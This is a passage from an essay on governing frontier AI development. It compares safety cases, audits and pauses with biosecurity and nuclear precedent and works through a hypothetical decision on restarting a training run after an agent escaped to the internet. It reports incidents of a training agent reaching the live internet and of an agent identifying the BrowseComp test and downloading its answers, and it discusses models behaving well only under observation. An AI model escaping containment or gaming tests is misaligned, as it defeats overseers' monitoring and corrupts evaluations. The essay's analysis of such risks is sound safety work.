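| Release | Customers and their systems | Alignment training, filters and investigations of suspicious use |

A single review at release would come too late, much as the biosecurity board saw the bird flu papers only after the viruses existed. The July and September incidents both happened at the research stage, before any customer could use the models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28) says that written safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run".

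Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The nuclear power and aviation industries use safety cases. OpenAI treats full safety cases as something to work towards, because new and unexpected behaviour can appear at each level of capability.

The September incident shows that even an early safety case can help people identify which part of the argument failed. IANS quoted OpenAI as saying, "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". OpenAI had also assumed that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false and the second held. If laboratories recorded every such failure, they would gradually learn how often their safety cases are wrong and would not have to borrow error rates from other fields.

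The reviews remain internal. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of company leaders and, unlike American biosafety committees, has no outside members. Senior management can reject the group's recommendations, though a board committee oversees those decisions. A rule like ARIA's, which requires published reasons for any departure from advice, would reveal when management had overruled the group.

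### Who audits the companies, and against what

In 2023 seven companies made voluntary commitments on AI safety to the Biden administration. O'Brien and Miller noted at the time that some of the commitments called for outside oversight without saying who would do the auditing or hold the companies to account.

The White House accord that companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026 is also voluntary, but it now has deadlines. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Reuters (December 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

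Auditors could therefore start a month before the standards exist and use that time to check whether each company follows its own rules, such as OpenAI's 30-minute limit for resolving an alarm. A harder problem is that the companies will choose and pay their auditors, as Brookhaven's director chose his panel. Companies also hire their own financial auditors, but those auditors apply standards that other people wrote and can be sued for careless work. An AI auditor would need similar protection against dismissal for an unwelcome finding.

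Some outside checks already exist. After the July break-in, OpenAI investigated with help from the security company CrowdStrike, while the research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own reports. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new agreements that let the American government test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. California has a transparency law for the most advanced AI which, unlike the accord, applies whether or not a company agrees to it. OpenAI (2026) has published a framework explaining how its practices match that law and the European Union's code of practice.

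### What makes AI different

AI agents do not occur in nature, so there is no observational bound on their risk like the one cosmic rays provide for particle colliders. A laboratory can partly make up for this by testing a model many times, which nobody could do with a pandemic. If a model completes 30,000 test tasks without trying to escape, the rule of three puts the rate of escape attempts below one in 10,000 tasks, with 95% confidence. This bound is useful, but it would still allow about 100 attempts over a million tasks.

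The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. Physicists did not have to consider whether cosmic rays behaved differently when observed. During the September incident, the agent guessed that its task came from BrowseComp, a published test of web searching, and downloaded the questions from the offline web to look for an answer. A model that recognises a test might behave well only during the test. Thousands of clean results would then be weak evidence of how it would behave on the next real task.

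Review also has to keep pace with new models. OpenAI said on August 7 that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, and it had released the model by September 11. If reviewers took the 90 days allowed for an American pathogen review, they would often finish reviewing a model after its successor had come out. They could do more good by approving the containment and the rules for stopping a run, which stay in use from one model to the next, and then checking each new model for abilities that those safeguards were not built to handle.

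AI laboratories face much more commercial pressure than the biologists of 1975, most of whom had nothing to sell. In September OpenAI stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription because Astra was using so much computing power. Safety checks compete with paying customers for the same machines, and OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers.

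Rivalry makes restraint harder still, because the least cautious company can set the pace for the rest, a version of the unilateralist's curse. But only a few companies can afford the largest training runs, so an agreement among them would need far fewer signatures than a pause in a field with thousands of laboratories. The agreement would still have to convince outsiders, which the influenza researchers' 2012 pause failed to do. All six companies in the White House accord are American, so it would not cover Chinese developers even if every signatory complied.

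### Lessons from genetics and nuclear technology

The 2023 letter cited human cloning, inherited changes to human genes and gain-of-function research as work that society had already paused. These examples show that people can stop profitable or interesting work for a time. The oversight that follows a pause may not last, though, since a later government scrapped the review system that came out of the gain-of-function pause.

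The comparison with recombinant DNA is weakest on containment. An AI agent can search for a way out of the laboratory, which the biologists' weakened bacteria could not do, and training that makes the agent more useful may also make it better at finding a way out. But Asilomar's sliding scale of containment, which was open to revision, still suits AI.

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines the attempts between 1944 and 1951 to put atomic energy under international control. It shows that even radical proposals can win wide support when a technology threatens human survival, but that the support may be fragile or cynical. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that secrecy may do harm, which agrees with Ord's criticism of the Los Alamos physicists. AI companies have both commercial and security secrets, so the temptation to withhold evidence is at least as strong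 as it was in the nuclear case.

Nuclear engineering is a less reliable guide for calculating risk, because a trained AI model has no list of parts with known failure rates. Inspectors can also count nuclear fuel, but a trained model is a file that anyone with access can copy. Large computing centres are easier to find and inspect than those copies, which favours controls on training over controls on models that have already spread.

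The Center on Long-Term Risk's six cases of self-restraint are too few to establish a general rule. But governments usually stepped in afterwards, which suggests that companies should write their voluntary procedures so that a regulator could adopt them.

### A worked example: whether to restart a training run

In a hypothetical case with invented figures, an agent at an AI laboratory reaches the internet during training. Monitors catch it, staff halt the run, and engineers close the gap that allowed it within two days. The training team wants to restart because each week of delay costs $20 million. Four safety researchers object that nobody had foreseen this gap, so there may be others.

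The head of research should not choose the assessors, because she wants the run to continue. The board's safety committee appoints a network engineer and an academic from outside the company, and an employee who neither trains nor sells the model. Members of the training team can explain the system but have no vote. Before the assessment starts, both sides write down what would change their minds. The training team would agree to wait if testers found a second gap. The objectors would be much less worried if the training machines had no physical connection to the internet.

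The training team argues that serious harm would require three failures during the rest of the run. It puts the chance of another escape at one in 1,000, the chance that monitors miss it at one in 100, and the chance that the agent then does serious damage at one in 100:

1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000

The objectors reply that the laboratory has written ten safety cases and that this incident has already proved one of them wrong. They take the chance of a flaw to be one in ten and guess that a flawed case would leave a one-in-10,000 chance of serious harm. The formula for argument error then gives:

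(10<sup>-7</sup> × 0.9) + (10<sup>-4</sup> × 0.1) ≈ 10<sup>-5</sup>

That is one in 100,000, about 100 times the training team's figure. The objectors' numbers are also uncertain. One failure in ten could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%, and the one in 10,000 is a guess. But almost all of the estimated risk now comes from the possible flaw, so refining the training team's three figures would hardly change the total. A second barrier that stopped nine out of ten of the harmful escapes that a flawed case would allow would reduce the risk to about one in a million. A barrier that relied on the same faulty software might not reduce the risk at all.

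The assessors therefore publish an exit condition before any testing begins:

1. Two separate barriers block the internet, and each one works when the other is switched off.
2. Testers, including the laboratory's strongest models, make 3,000 attempts to get out, and all of them fail.
3. Staff stage 300 escapes without warning the monitoring team, which detects every one.
4. If the laboratory has not met these conditions within 30 days, the board's committee either ends the run or publishes its reasons for extending the pause.

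By the rule of three, 300 detections out of 300 would support the training team's figure of one in 100 for a missed escape. The 3,000 failed attempts would not support its figure of one in 1,000 for an escape during the whole run, because they exclude only a rate above one in 1,000 per attempt, and a determined agent might make thousands of attempts. This is a good reason to remove the connection altogether, as the objectors wanted. The assessors also decide to end the run if testers get out twice. Without that rule, the laboratory could keep fixing gaps and repeating the test until it happened to pass.

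An outside group such as METR then has three weeks to look for mistakes in the safety case. The pause makes this easier because the model does not change during the review. The reviewers choose which records to read and can say publicly if the laboratory refuses to show them something. They must find the assumption most likely to fail, and the training team has to answer them in writing.

The laboratory warns its rivals about the gap at once, since they may use the same software. Before it restarts the run, it publishes an account of the incident, the assumption that failed, the test results and the outside review. The objectors write their own statement. Unlike CERN, the laboratory allows a week for replies before it settles the final wording. It holds back only technical details that would help an attacker, and the reviewers confirm that it has withheld nothing else.

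Suppose that on the ninth day testers find a second gap. The training team had agreed in advance that this would change its mind, so it agrees to disconnect the machines. There is still the objection that the agent had looked for a way out, which better barriers don't address. After its September incident, OpenAI decided not to resume training the model involved, even though the training process had correctly penalised the behaviour. The invented laboratory could likewise abandon this version and restart from a copy saved before the behaviour appeared, if it can establish through testing when the behaviour began.
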